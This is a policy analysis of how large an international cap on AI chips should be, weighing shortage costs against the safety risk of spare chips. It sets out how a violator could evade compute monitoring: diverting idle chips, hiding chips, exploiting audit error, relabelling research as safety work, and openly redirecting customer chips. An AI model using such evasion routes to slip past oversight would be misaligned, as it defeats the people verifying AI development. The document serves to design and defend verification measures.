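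The $10.3 trillion does not measure what a cap would cost, because money and labor that don't go into data centers can go elsewhere. The boom has already displaced some other activity. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

None of these estimates includes the value of inference. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity benefit, so its figures would be the same if the new data centers produced nothing. Carollo and colleagues looked for such a benefit and found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This suggests a cap near today's stock would do little immediate damage to measured output, but we can't tell from this how much future growth the cap would prevent.

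### Gan's budget for lost services

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the services that customers lose, without converting the loss into money. In the model, an AI company initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. A regulator can shift more to safety research, as long as the loss to customers stays within a fixed limit.

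The value of the service at any moment depends on model quality and on the amount of computing that serves customers:

Service value = √(model quality × customer computing)

Because value is modeled as proportional to the square root of computing, customers need four times as much computing to get twice the value, and the last unit they receive is worth half as much as the average unit. In Gan's main example, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months of rapid AI progress, or about 2.1 months of service. If research keeps its share of computing, customers' share can fall until √(new share ÷ old share) equals 0.885, which takes it from 45 to 35.2 percent. A 22 percent cut in customers' computing therefore reduces their services by 11.5 percent.

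The same rule can be used to calculate the headroom that corresponds to an acceptable loss. If model quality stays the same and the number of chips serving customers shrinks in proportion to the cap, the headroom is (1 – loss)². An acceptable loss of 5 percent gives a headroom of 0.90, and a loss of 25 percent gives 0.56. Shifting computing from research to serving customers would reduce the loss at any given cap.

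The square-root relationship between computing and services in Gan's model is equivalent to an elasticity of 2, the value that produced the smallest losses in the worked example. In Gan's model, halving the computing used for customers reduces services by 29 percent, whereas the lost surplus in the example is 9 percent of spending. The two figures are consistent because they measure the loss differently. The example subtracts the cost of the chips that are no longer bought, while in Gan's model the company keeps those chips and uses them for safety research. The example also measures the loss against spending, which is half of the service's total value when the elasticity is 2.

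If demand is less elastic than Gan assumes, customers lose more from each chip taken away. The square root is an assumption, not an estimate from data, so a negotiator should test other values before relying on the headroom figures.

The budget also means little without a time period. Gan's 11.5 percent of services over 18 months is only 0.37 percent over five years, because the model assumes that both computing and quality grow very fast. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), includes a policy under which customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. They lose all of their services over two years but only 13 percent over five, a figure few governments could use to defend the policy.

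Delays in improving models can cost customers more than a shortage of chips. In Gan's model, a tenfold improvement in quality is worth as much as ten times as much computing, so giving up that improvement costs as much as losing 90 percent of the chips. An agreement that restricts training, as MIRI's draft does, would cause that kind of loss however many chips it allowed. Negotiators should estimate this loss separately from the cost of the cap, because otherwise a larger cap will wrongly appear to reduce it.

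### Whether a shortfall would slow growth

The loss could be much larger than the worked example's $34 billion a year worldwide if AI makes the whole economy grow faster, because losses would then compound. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year and one of 2.8 points by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If a tight cap prevented a tenth of the extra growth Goldman Sachs forecasts, annual US GDP would be about $50 billion lower after one year and about $500 billion lower after ten, at the economy's present size.

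The supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* projects economic growth of 50 percent in 2032, with the cap-and-trade system in force. *Plan A* doesn't predict that the agreement will be adopted, but it does present the agreement's effects as predictions, including this growth figure. If the figure is right, a rising cap would be compatible with very rapid growth, but each chip withheld would also cost the economy far more than it does today.

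The projection depends on strong assumptions. Windfall Trust reports that the supplement assumes AI will soon be able to replace human researchers and that work only humans can do will contribute almost nothing to output. The newsletter contrasts this with a study by Cunningham and others, who found that AI now contributes too little to research and development to produce self-sustaining acceleration, though its contribution is rising. Krier also doubts that businesses would adopt AI fast enough for 50 percent growth. The projection is better treated as an extreme case than as a basis for sizing a cap.

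Others would reply that most of AI's value comes from a few uses that would continue under rationing. A drug company would keep using AI to search for medicines even if tokens cost twice as much. Most current use doesn't need the best models, since whoisnnamdi finds that the median OpenRouter user uses models far from the frontier. If 62.5 percent of the work moved to models that need a fifth as many chips, half the chips otherwise needed could serve every request. The loss would then be the difference in quality, and Epoch AI expects small models to keep catching up quickly with today's best.

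This reply is persuasive when the shortfall is modest, but it can mislead when the shortfall is large. The cost of a cap depends on the uses it eliminates, which can be valuable even if the surviving uses are worth far more. In the worked example, the lost inference was worth on average 1.2 times its cost at an elasticity of 2, but twice its cost at an elasticity of 0.5.

High prices also discourage people from trying uses whose value nobody knows yet. Agents went from a minor use to a major source of demand in about a year, partly because developers could afford to experiment with them. If a cap had priced out those experiments in 2025, its estimated economic cost would have been low at the time, because no estimate of demand yet included the uses it prevented.

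## Estimating the safety cost of a cap set too high

When a cap exceeds the need, the surplus is safety slack, which chip owners could use to build more capable AI. If the need is 10 million H100e and headroom is 1.1, the cap is 1.1 times the need and the slack is 1 million H100e. In 90 days, those chips could perform about three times as many operations as the largest training run with a published figure.

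### What spare chips can do

The obvious use for spare chips is training a new model, but they can also run the smaller experiments in which researchers try out new algorithms. They can also run copies of an existing model that work as AI researchers, writing code and launching experiments themselves. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more computing speeds up AI research through both the experiments and the AI researchers.

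One million H100e running Kimi K2.6 could host about 1.8 million AI researchers. This assumes that the chips generate about 63 million tokens a second, which is Epoch AI's rate for 128,000-token prompts, and that each agent uses 35 tokens a second. With a model that needed four times as much computing per token, the number would fall to about 450,000. An owner couldn't use all of the slack to host agents, because they would also need chips for the experiments they designed. AI-driven research still uses a fairly small share of computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that it took about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D computing in one week of July.

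### Which chips convert easily

The leading developers already train and serve models on the same kinds of chips. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 is training Grok 5 while supplying Anthropic under a deal that covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs (新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026)). Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can also be switched easily between inference and training. Anthropic uses both, along with Nvidia's GPUs. Most of its computing budget in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

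For companies, contracts can be a bigger obstacle to reassigning chips than hardware. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, reports that xAI can take back the Colossus capacity it rents to Anthropic at 90 days' notice. Google signed long leases for its TPUs without such a clause and now has too few for its own work. Developers may also be unable to reassign the chips that cloud companies use to host their models. A government could override all of these contracts, so they offer little protection against a state that breaks the international agreement.

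Some inference chips are less useful for training. Nvidia's H20 trains far more slowly than an H100, and chips like Groq's would probably be worse, because they have little memory and training needs far more of it than inference. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, whereas running a model at 4-bit precision takes half a byte. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, that is about 16 terabytes for training and 500 gigabytes for inference.

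A chip that could only do inference would be better for an agreement, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such chips among the technologies that still need to be developed. Even if the restriction worked perfectly, the chip could run AI systems that do research and handle the part of training that consists of inference. Negotiators can therefore give less weight to inference-only chips when they estimate how much training the slack allows, but not when they estimate how many of these AI systems it could run.

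Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between ordinary chips. Inspectors might allow fast links within a group of 128 chips, but only enough outside bandwidth to carry text. At Epoch AI's rate for short prompts, 128 H100e would send and receive about 12 megabytes of tokens a second. To train a trillion-parameter model together, groups would have to exchange about 2 terabytes after each update. Each exchange would take two days at that speed, and training requires thousands of updates. A group working alone would need about 60 years to perform 10^26 operations.

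This limit would weaken as developers learned to compress updates or exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart expect these advances and warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Slack spread over 200 small data centers would then be nearly as useful as slack in one place.

### One million spare chips for 90 days

The computing that slack provides is a simple product:

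Operations = spare chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

One million H100e, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second at 40 percent utilization. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), that is about 3 × 10^27 operations. The 10^15 figure is roughly an H100's speed at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI uses for its H100e counts, the total would be about 6 × 10^27.

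The largest published figure for a training run is nearly 10^27 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes it from a New York Times analysis. A September list from Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's models seem to need much less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

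| Training run | Operations | Time on 1 million spare H100e | Runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest run that MIRI's draft would ban | 10^24 | 42 minutes | 3,100 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 3 days | 31 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 14 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 10^27 | 29 days | 3 |

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that keeping slack small will not reliably prevent a dangerous training run. About 32,000 H100e could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 0.16 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and no forecast of need will be that precise. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about the disclosure, raises the concern that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if they aren't already. One commenter guesses that Anthropic's most capable models took more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5,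 but that newer methods could now match that model with about 10^26.

Hidden chips add to the problem. If inspectors failed to find 1.5 percent of 20 million H100e, as Plan A assumes, the owners of those 300,000 H100e could perform 10^26 operations in ten days. A cap can't reliably prevent one frontier-scale run, but it can limit how many runs, experiments and AI researchers a violator has the compute for, and so how fast the violator improves on today's models.

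Even at a headroom of 1, the chips kept for the busiest hour are spare the rest of the time. If the peak is twice the average, half of the chips serving customers are idle at a typical moment. For every million such chips, the idle time over 90 days is enough for about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Daily interruptions would disrupt a large training run, but many small experiments could stop and restart.

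### How computing affects the pace of AI progress

A simulation with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates how much a developer's progress slows when it loses nine tenths of its R&D computing. The simulation cuts the computing for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs by the same proportion, then holds it fixed. Moving from one capability milestone to the next takes about six times as long as with the full amount, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

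The slowdown is smaller than the cut because progress also comes from better software. It can be written as:

Slowdown = (R × k^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here k is the factor by which computing falls, R is the factor by which research effort falls as a result, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the developer can't make up for lost chips with better algorithms, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10. If they barely get harder to find, the slowdown equals R.

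If research effort responds to computing at a constant rate, the median result means the pace of progress is proportional to R&D computing raised to the power 0.78. With 10 percent less computing, the same progress would take about 9 percent longer. Doubling the computing would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, or between 1.5 and 1.9 times across the 80 percent range. If an agreement leaves 1 million H100e for permitted research, a violator who secretly added 1 million H100e of slack would speed up progress by about 70 percent.

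These smaller changes are extrapolations from a tenfold cut. The simulation also treats AI development as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes have to start again, which is harder with fewer chips. The true slowdown is therefore probably somewhat larger. The results depend heavily on the current rate of software progress, which is uncertain, and on a poll of AI researchers about how much that progress depends on experiments. The results apply best to a period when AI does much of the research. For a cut made two years before AI automates coding, the median slowdown is closer to five.

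*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) starts from current practice, with an example in which an AI company devotes 64 percent of its computing to capabilities R&D. The paper roughly estimates that limiting that share to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That delay could be lost if a cap were loose enough for companies to restore the old share without cutting service to customers.

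### Computing and the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a more concrete measure of progress. The research group METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The model has two equations:

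Time horizon = F(A × C)

Growth of A per year ∝ A^(1 – β) × E^λ

C is the computing used for training, E is the computing used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The function F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Over time, the percentage growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that of E. Because computing and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of R&D computing would also halve that of the time horizon.

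They then applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows more slowly after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time is delayed by seven years.

The evidence for the rule is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used similar algorithms but different amounts of computing. A single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons, but gains leveled off for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

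A fixed stock would have a stronger effect than the slowdown they studied. The second equation implies that if experiments stop growing, algorithms keep improving, but at a falling rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and they set λ ÷ β at 0.95. If λ is 1, efficiency would rise 2.2-fold in the first year after computing stopped growing and about 7-fold in five years, compared with 525-fold if the old trend continued. If λ is 0.5, it would rise about 16-fold in five years.

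By this estimate, a fixed stock slows software progress a great deal but doesn't stop it. After five years, one million spare H100e would be equivalent to 7 to 16 million today. The AI Futures Project's model also shows a large slowdown. Under one forecaster's assumptions, stopping the growth of R&D computing at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, although the result is very sensitive to the date when growth stops.

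The biggest weakness of Whitfill and colleagues' model is that it rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption. It treats experiments as the only limit on research, so adding AI researchers makes no difference. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, better software leads to faster research, and progress accelerates if a parameter, r, is greater than 1. This parameter, which corresponds roughly to λ ÷ β, combines the difficulty of finding new ideas with the diminishing returns to adding researchers. The estimate of 0.95 is so close to 1 that a small error could reverse the conclusion. If r is above 1, progress could speed up on a fixed stock of chips until software approached its physical limits, and slack would help determine how many AI researchers were working at the start.

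A single algorithmic discovery can also make spare chips much more useful. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computing, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A tenfold discovery would make 1 million spare H100e as useful as 10 million. Epoch AI hypothesized that key advances depend on large amounts of computing. If so, a cap would make such discoveries less likely, but they could still be made on the chips that the agreement allows for research.

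### Does slack matter if inspectors monitor use?

Slack in a generous cap would be harmless if inspectors knew what every chip was doing. But Scher and Thiergart think many methods of checking workloads would be hard to secure against a determined government. In one of the better methods, inspectors rerun samples of declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet. Dean and Larsen's fuller account of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), argues that extra auditing could keep errors in companies' reports of how they use computing to about 6 percent. On a stock of 20 million H100e, an error of that size would be 1.2 million H100e.

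When monitoring fails, the number of idle chips limits how much a violator can do without anyone noticing. A company that diverts busy chips from customers has to slow its service, raise prices or turn people away, and customers will complain even if inspectors see nothing. Diverting idle chips has none of these effects. The harm also depends on how long the diversion lasts. One million spare H100e perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in a week, more than twice the upper limit for most Claude models. With 100,000, the same work takes ten weeks, which gives inspectors much more time to find it.

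Slack therefore matters less when inspections are frequent and reliable. A negotiator who expects inspectors to catch any diversion within days can accept more slack than one who expects detection to take months. In either case, inspectors need to check that chips declared idle really are idle.

### Redirecting chips from customers

Critics of this focus on slack point out that a government can take chips away from customers at any time. It could start running AI researchers on them almost overnight, since that is itself inference, while a large training run would take longer to organize. A country that held 10 million H100e and redirected half of them could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, around 16 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

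This criticism is correct, and it changes how much a given amount of slack should worry negotiators. In a secret violation, 1 million spare H100e might be nearly all the compute the violator has. In an open breakout, the total stock matters far more. For the country above, the same slack would raise the redirected capacity from 5 million to 6 million H100e and, by the 0.78 rule, speed up progress by only about 15 percent.

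An open breakout has drawbacks for the government that attempts it. Businesses and hospitals would lose services at once, and other countries would know within hours that something had changed. Those countries might have time to respond before a new model was ready, though perhaps not before large numbers of AI researchers had started work.

The threat would also be unequal. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing as China. It would have the same advantage in a breakout if both countries kept their present shares and redirected the same fraction of their computing. China could reasonably object to the size of the American stock even if every American chip were serving customers.

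Growing demand makes this problem worse. If demand doubles and negotiators double the cap to match, headroom stays the same, but each country has twice as many chips to redirect. By the 0.78 rule, a breakout would proceed about 1.7 times as fast. Chips are also hard to remove once companies have installed them.

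## Deciding how much headroom to allow

If a fixed cap allows twice as many chips as are needed on its first day, growing demand will soon use up much of that headroom. Negotiators have to decide how long the headroom should last and how much risk of a shortfall they will accept. They can also create headroom without permitting more chips by having AI companies shift computing power from research to serving customers.

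### How long headroom lasts

Suppose demand for tokens grows by a factor of d each year, and each unit of capped capacity produces e times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. The need then grows by a factor of d ÷ e a year. A starting headroom of H falls to 1, the point at which shortfalls begin, after:

Years = ln H ÷ ln(d ÷ e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If e is at least as large as d, the need doesn't grow and the headroom never runs out.

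Epoch AI estimates that token use has recently grown about tenfold a year. Li's figures imply that better-balanced chips alone raised inference per unit of computing speed by a factor of about 1.8 in a year. At these rates (d = 10 and e = 1.8), a headroom of 2 lasts about 5 months. If demand grows only threefold a year, the same headroom lasts about 16 months.

The table shows how long a headroom of 2 lasts in other cases. The slowest growth rate, 2.2, comes from Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2026 to 2030.

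| Yearly growth in demand (d) | e = 1.25 | e = 1.8 | e = 2.5 | e = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 16 months | 46 months | No limit |
| 2.2 times | 15 months | 41 months | No limit | No limit |

Compared with a headroom of 2, a headroom of 4 lasts twice as long and a headroom of 1.5 lasts a little more than half as long. Extra chips therefore add little time when demand is growing fast. With e at 1.8, a cap that had to last three years would need a headroom of 4.6 if demand tripled each year and about 170 if it grew tenfold each year. Even with a headroom of 4.6, 78 percent of the permitted chips would be slack on the first day.

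Spending gives a rough check on these growth rates. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If the need for inference grew three- or fourfold a year, a headroom of 2 would last six to eight months. Both companies also buy computing for research, and they are growing faster than the industry, so the world's need for inference is probably growing more slowly. But the world's stock of chips was on course to grow 2.7-fold in 2026, and rental prices rose anyway, which suggests that demand for computing grew even faster. Unless research accounts for most of that growth, a headroom of 2 at the start of 2026 would have lasted less than nine months.

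The unit of the cap also affects e. Under a cap on electric power, chips that do 30 percent more operations per watt each year would raise e from 1.8 to about 2.3. If demand tripled each year, a headroom of 2 would then last more than 30 months instead of 16. Under a cap written in Epoch AI's inference index, better chips would not raise e, and without software improvements the same headroom would last less than 8 months.

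### Why efficiency gains slow under a cap

The value of e will probably fall once a cap takes effect, because part of the gain comes from new chips and a cap allows far fewer of them. In Li's figures, computing grew by a factor of 2.6 and inference by a factor of 4.6. If those figures describe the whole stock, owners added 1.6 units of computing and 3.6 units of inference for every unit of each they had at the start of the year, so new chips provided about 2.25 times as much inference per H100e as old ones. New chips made up about 62 percent of the stock by the end of the year.

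Once a fixed cap is full, owners can add new chips only by removing old ones. If chips last five years, owners replace about a fifth of the stock each year, so e is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25, or 1.25. If demand tripled each year, a headroom of 2 would last 10 months instead of 16.

Software and smaller models would still help. The middle estimate for all efficiency gains is a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing that by 1.8 leaves a factor of about 2 that doesn't depend on new chips, and multiplying 2 by 1.25 gives an e of about 2.5 under a cap.

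Owners could also scrap chips early. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts, which keep chips in use for several years. But when a cap in H100e makes inference scarce, owners can replace an old chip with a new one that provides more than twice the inference, without using any of the remaining allowance. If owners replaced half their stock in a year, hardware alone would give an e of about 1.6. They would have little reason to replace chips early while headroom was ample, so e would probably be lowest in the early years of a generous cap.

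### Choosing a cap when the need is uncertain

The duration formula assumes that negotiators know the need on the first day, but they will have only a forecast with a wide range. Inventory theory has a method for choosing a number from such a range, called the newsvendor rule after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller wastes money by ordering too many and loses sales by ordering too few, so the best order depends on which mistake costs more.

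To apply the rule to chips, consider raising a proposed cap by one chip. If the need turns out to be above the cap, the extra chip reduces the shortfall. If the need turns out to be below it, the extra chip is slack. Negotiators should keep raising the cap until the expected benefit of one more chip equals its expected harm, which happens when:

Probability that the need is below the cap = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + slack cost)

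The shortage cost is the economic loss from one missing chip, and the slack cost is the expected harm from one spare chip over the same period.

Suppose the median forecast of need is 40 million H100e and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the need will be between 20 million and 80 million. If each H100e of slack does three times as much harm as each H100e of shortage, the cap should have a 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 percent, chance of covering the need. The 25th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations below the median, so the cap should be 40 million ÷ 2^0.67, or about 25 million H100e.

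A negotiator who chooses 25 million accepts a three-in-four chance of some shortfall. If the need turned out to be 40 million and the elasticity of demand were 1, prices would rise 60 percent and the lost surplus would be about 9 percent of uncapped spending.

| Slack cost ÷ shortage cost | Percentile of forecast need | Cap | Headroom at the median need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75th | 64 million H100e | 1.6 |
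| 1 | 50th | 40 million H100e | 1.0 |
| 2 | 33rd | 30 million H100e | 0.74 |
| 3 | 25th | 25 million H100e | 0.63 |
| 10 | 9th | 16 million H100e | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1st | 8 million H100e | 0.20 |

The cap also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If slack is three times as bad as shortage, a standard deviation of a factor of 3 would lower the cap to 19 million H100e, and a factor of 1.3 would raise it to 34 million. AI companies that want a looser cap therefore have a reason to give negotiators good data on how they use their chips.

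The rule gives the right cap for one date only. If the need grows by a factor of 1.67 a year, as it does when d is 3 and e is 1.8, the median need after a year is 67 million H100e, and a cap of 25 million is at about the 8th percentile. Keeping that cap would mean treating slack as about 12 times as bad as shortage, even if the negotiators' view of the two had not changed.

### What the cost ratio implies in money

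A ratio of 3 is hard to judge without converting it to dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 per hour of H100e capacity in 2024, or roughly $17,500 a year for a chip running continuously. With a cap of 25 million and an elasticity of 1, the average missing chip would cost the economy about 1.5 times its rent, or $26,000 a year. A negotiator who uses a ratio of 3 is therefore assuming that a slack chip causes about $77,000 in expected harm a year, or $77 billion for a million of them.

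If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, raising the chance of one by about 0.08 percentage points a year would do about $80 billion of expected harm annually. A million slack chips would do that much harm if they raised the risk by that amount. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but people can at least say whether they think the 0.08 figure is too high or too low.

### Weaknesses of the newsvendor rule

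The rule wrongly assumes that catastrophic harm rises in proportion to the number of slack chips. The first 32,000 or so spare H100e do a disproportionate share of the damage, because they are enough for one frontier-scale training run. After that, harm probably rises more slowly than the number of chips. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies that doubling computing makes it only about 1.6 times as fast. If harm levels off in this way, the best cap could be either very tight or fairly loose, and a compromise could be worse than both.

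The rule also ignores the danger of an open breakout using chips that had been serving customers. By Forethought's figures, total computing under Plan A would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times as fast as it would have without the buildup. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast.

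Negotiators can include this danger by subtracting it from the benefit of each extra chip:

Probability that the need is below the cap = (shortage cost – breakout cost) ÷ (shortage cost + slack cost)

The breakout cost is the expected harm from permitting one more chip, whether or not it is idle. If the breakout cost is a quarter of the shortage cost, the cap in the example falls from 25 million to about 22 million H100e. If it exceeds the shortage cost, the formula gives no positive cap, which roughly matches the position of someone who would rather shut the chips down.

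Governments will disagree about all of these costs. Suppose one government believes that a million slack chips raise the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and another believes they raise it by 0.01 points. If both use the same forecast and assume that missing chips become more valuable as the cap tightens, the first would choose a cap of about 13 million H100e and the second about 46 million. The second cap is less than four times the first, which is a large gap but much smaller than the 100-fold disagreement about the danger.

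The two governments might therefore be able to agree on a number while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. They would also have reasons to misstate their views, because a country that rents out chips gains from scarcity, while one that buys its inference abroad pays higher prices. Supporters of Plan A would consider a shortage more harmful still, because a painful one could break up the agreement.

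The tails of the forecast are the hardest part to estimate. If one standard deviation were a factor of 2, a forecast as far off as Tirias Research's, which was 33 times too low, would happen about once in 4 million tries. That forecast was for tokens, and efficiency gains make the resulting error in chip demand smaller, but the assumed distribution clearly understates the chance of large errors.

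This matters a great deal for a ratio of 10 or 100, because those ratios depend on the 9th or 1st percentile, and the record of past forecasts is too short to estimate either. It matters less for a cap at the 25th percentile, which doesn't depend on how far the need might rise above the median.

Demand and danger are also likely to rise together. If demand far exceeds the forecast, the most likely reason is that models have become much more capable, which would make a shortage of chips more harmful and spare chips more dangerous. Negotiators who estimate these harms from today's models could underestimate both.

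### Moving computing from research to customers

An agreement that restricts research can give customers more computing without permitting any more chips. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, an AI company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities R&D and 19 percent for serving customers. If it cuts capabilities R&D to 19 percent, it can raise the customers' share to 51 percent, or 2.7 times as much. It can also raise the shares for misuse monitors and for other research, mainly on safety, each from 4 to 11 percent.

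Real companies would gain different amounts, depending on how much of their computing already serves customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Raising that share to 51 percent would give its customers more than 1.5 times as much computing. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference, so the same change would have given customers only 1.3 times as much. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025 and would have gained almost nothing.

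The gain for the whole world is smaller still, because the leading developers together probably use less than half of its AI computing. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all five had raised the share of their computing that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, they would have freed about 2 million H100e. If all other chips were already serving customers of some kind, the world's total computing for customers would have risen by only 18 percent.

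Negotiators also have to avoid double-counting the chips freed from capabilities R&D. If their estimate of need already assumes that companies will stop most of this R&D, the freed chips provide no extra headroom.

### Checking how companies use their chips

A limit on research works only if outsiders can check it. The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute disclosures, which are regular, independently audited reports of how a company uses its computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development without shutting off the chips depends on these disclosures. Without them, a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring.

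In Larsen and Dean's version, a company logs every job on its chips, including the user, the type of chip, the hours and the data. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else, and the company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100e. It publishes each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities R&D.

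Auditors have to confirm that the company is using the chips they can see as it claims, and that it has no others. Inspectors enforcing a stock cap would already be checking for hidden chips, so a cap and a research limit could share much of their verification.

Classifying the work is harder, because safety research often improves capabilities too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will exactly capture the work that speeds up AI progress. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities R&D than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but a limit would then also restrict safety research and service to customers.

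The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares instead. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving about 5 percent for capabilities R&D. They would also have to publish nearly all of the safety work, so a company that labeled capabilities research as safety work would share the results with its competitors. Auditors would then have less need to judge each project's purpose.

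But a company could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A minimum share for customers also works poorly with generous headroom. If customers didn't want 70 percent of a company's chips, the company would have to cut prices until they did or leave other chips idle to meet the percentage, and idle chips are the slack that the cap is supposed to limit.

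Some reporting has begun without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes reports that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D computing in one week of July. Larsen and Dean's illustration uses nearly the same proportion.

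### What a 15 percent limit would gain

Larsen and Dean expect to gain a year by limiting capabilities R&D to 15 percent of each company's computing. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. OpenAI's total computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the limit would set research computing back to its level of about a year earlier, and growth would then resume.

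If there were also a fixed stock cap, research computing couldn't grow back, and the delay should be longer than a year. By the 0.78 rule, from the simulation in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a company whose total computing stayed the same would progress about a third as fast with the limit as without it.

Errors in the disclosures would weaken the limit. Even with the 6-percentage-point error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve, a company that reports using 15 percent of its computing for research could actually be using 21 percent. That is 40 percent more research computing than the agreement allows, and by the 0.78 rule the company would make progress about 30 percent faster.

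Moving research computing to serving customers gives them only a one-time gain. With e at 1.8, a 2.7-fold increase lasts as long as a headroom of 2.7 would, which is about 7 months if demand grows tenfold a year and 23 months if it triples. With e at 1.25, it lasts 6 to 14 months. The 18 percent worldwide gain would last one to four months with e at 1.8.

The research limit would slow efficiency gains, because some capabilities R&D reduces the computing needed to run models. It might also slow demand, if fewer new models appeared to attract new uses. Once research is down to 15 percent, companies have little computing left to shift to customers. Stopping capabilities R&D completely would give customers about 25 percent more computing, enough for two to six months of growth in demand.

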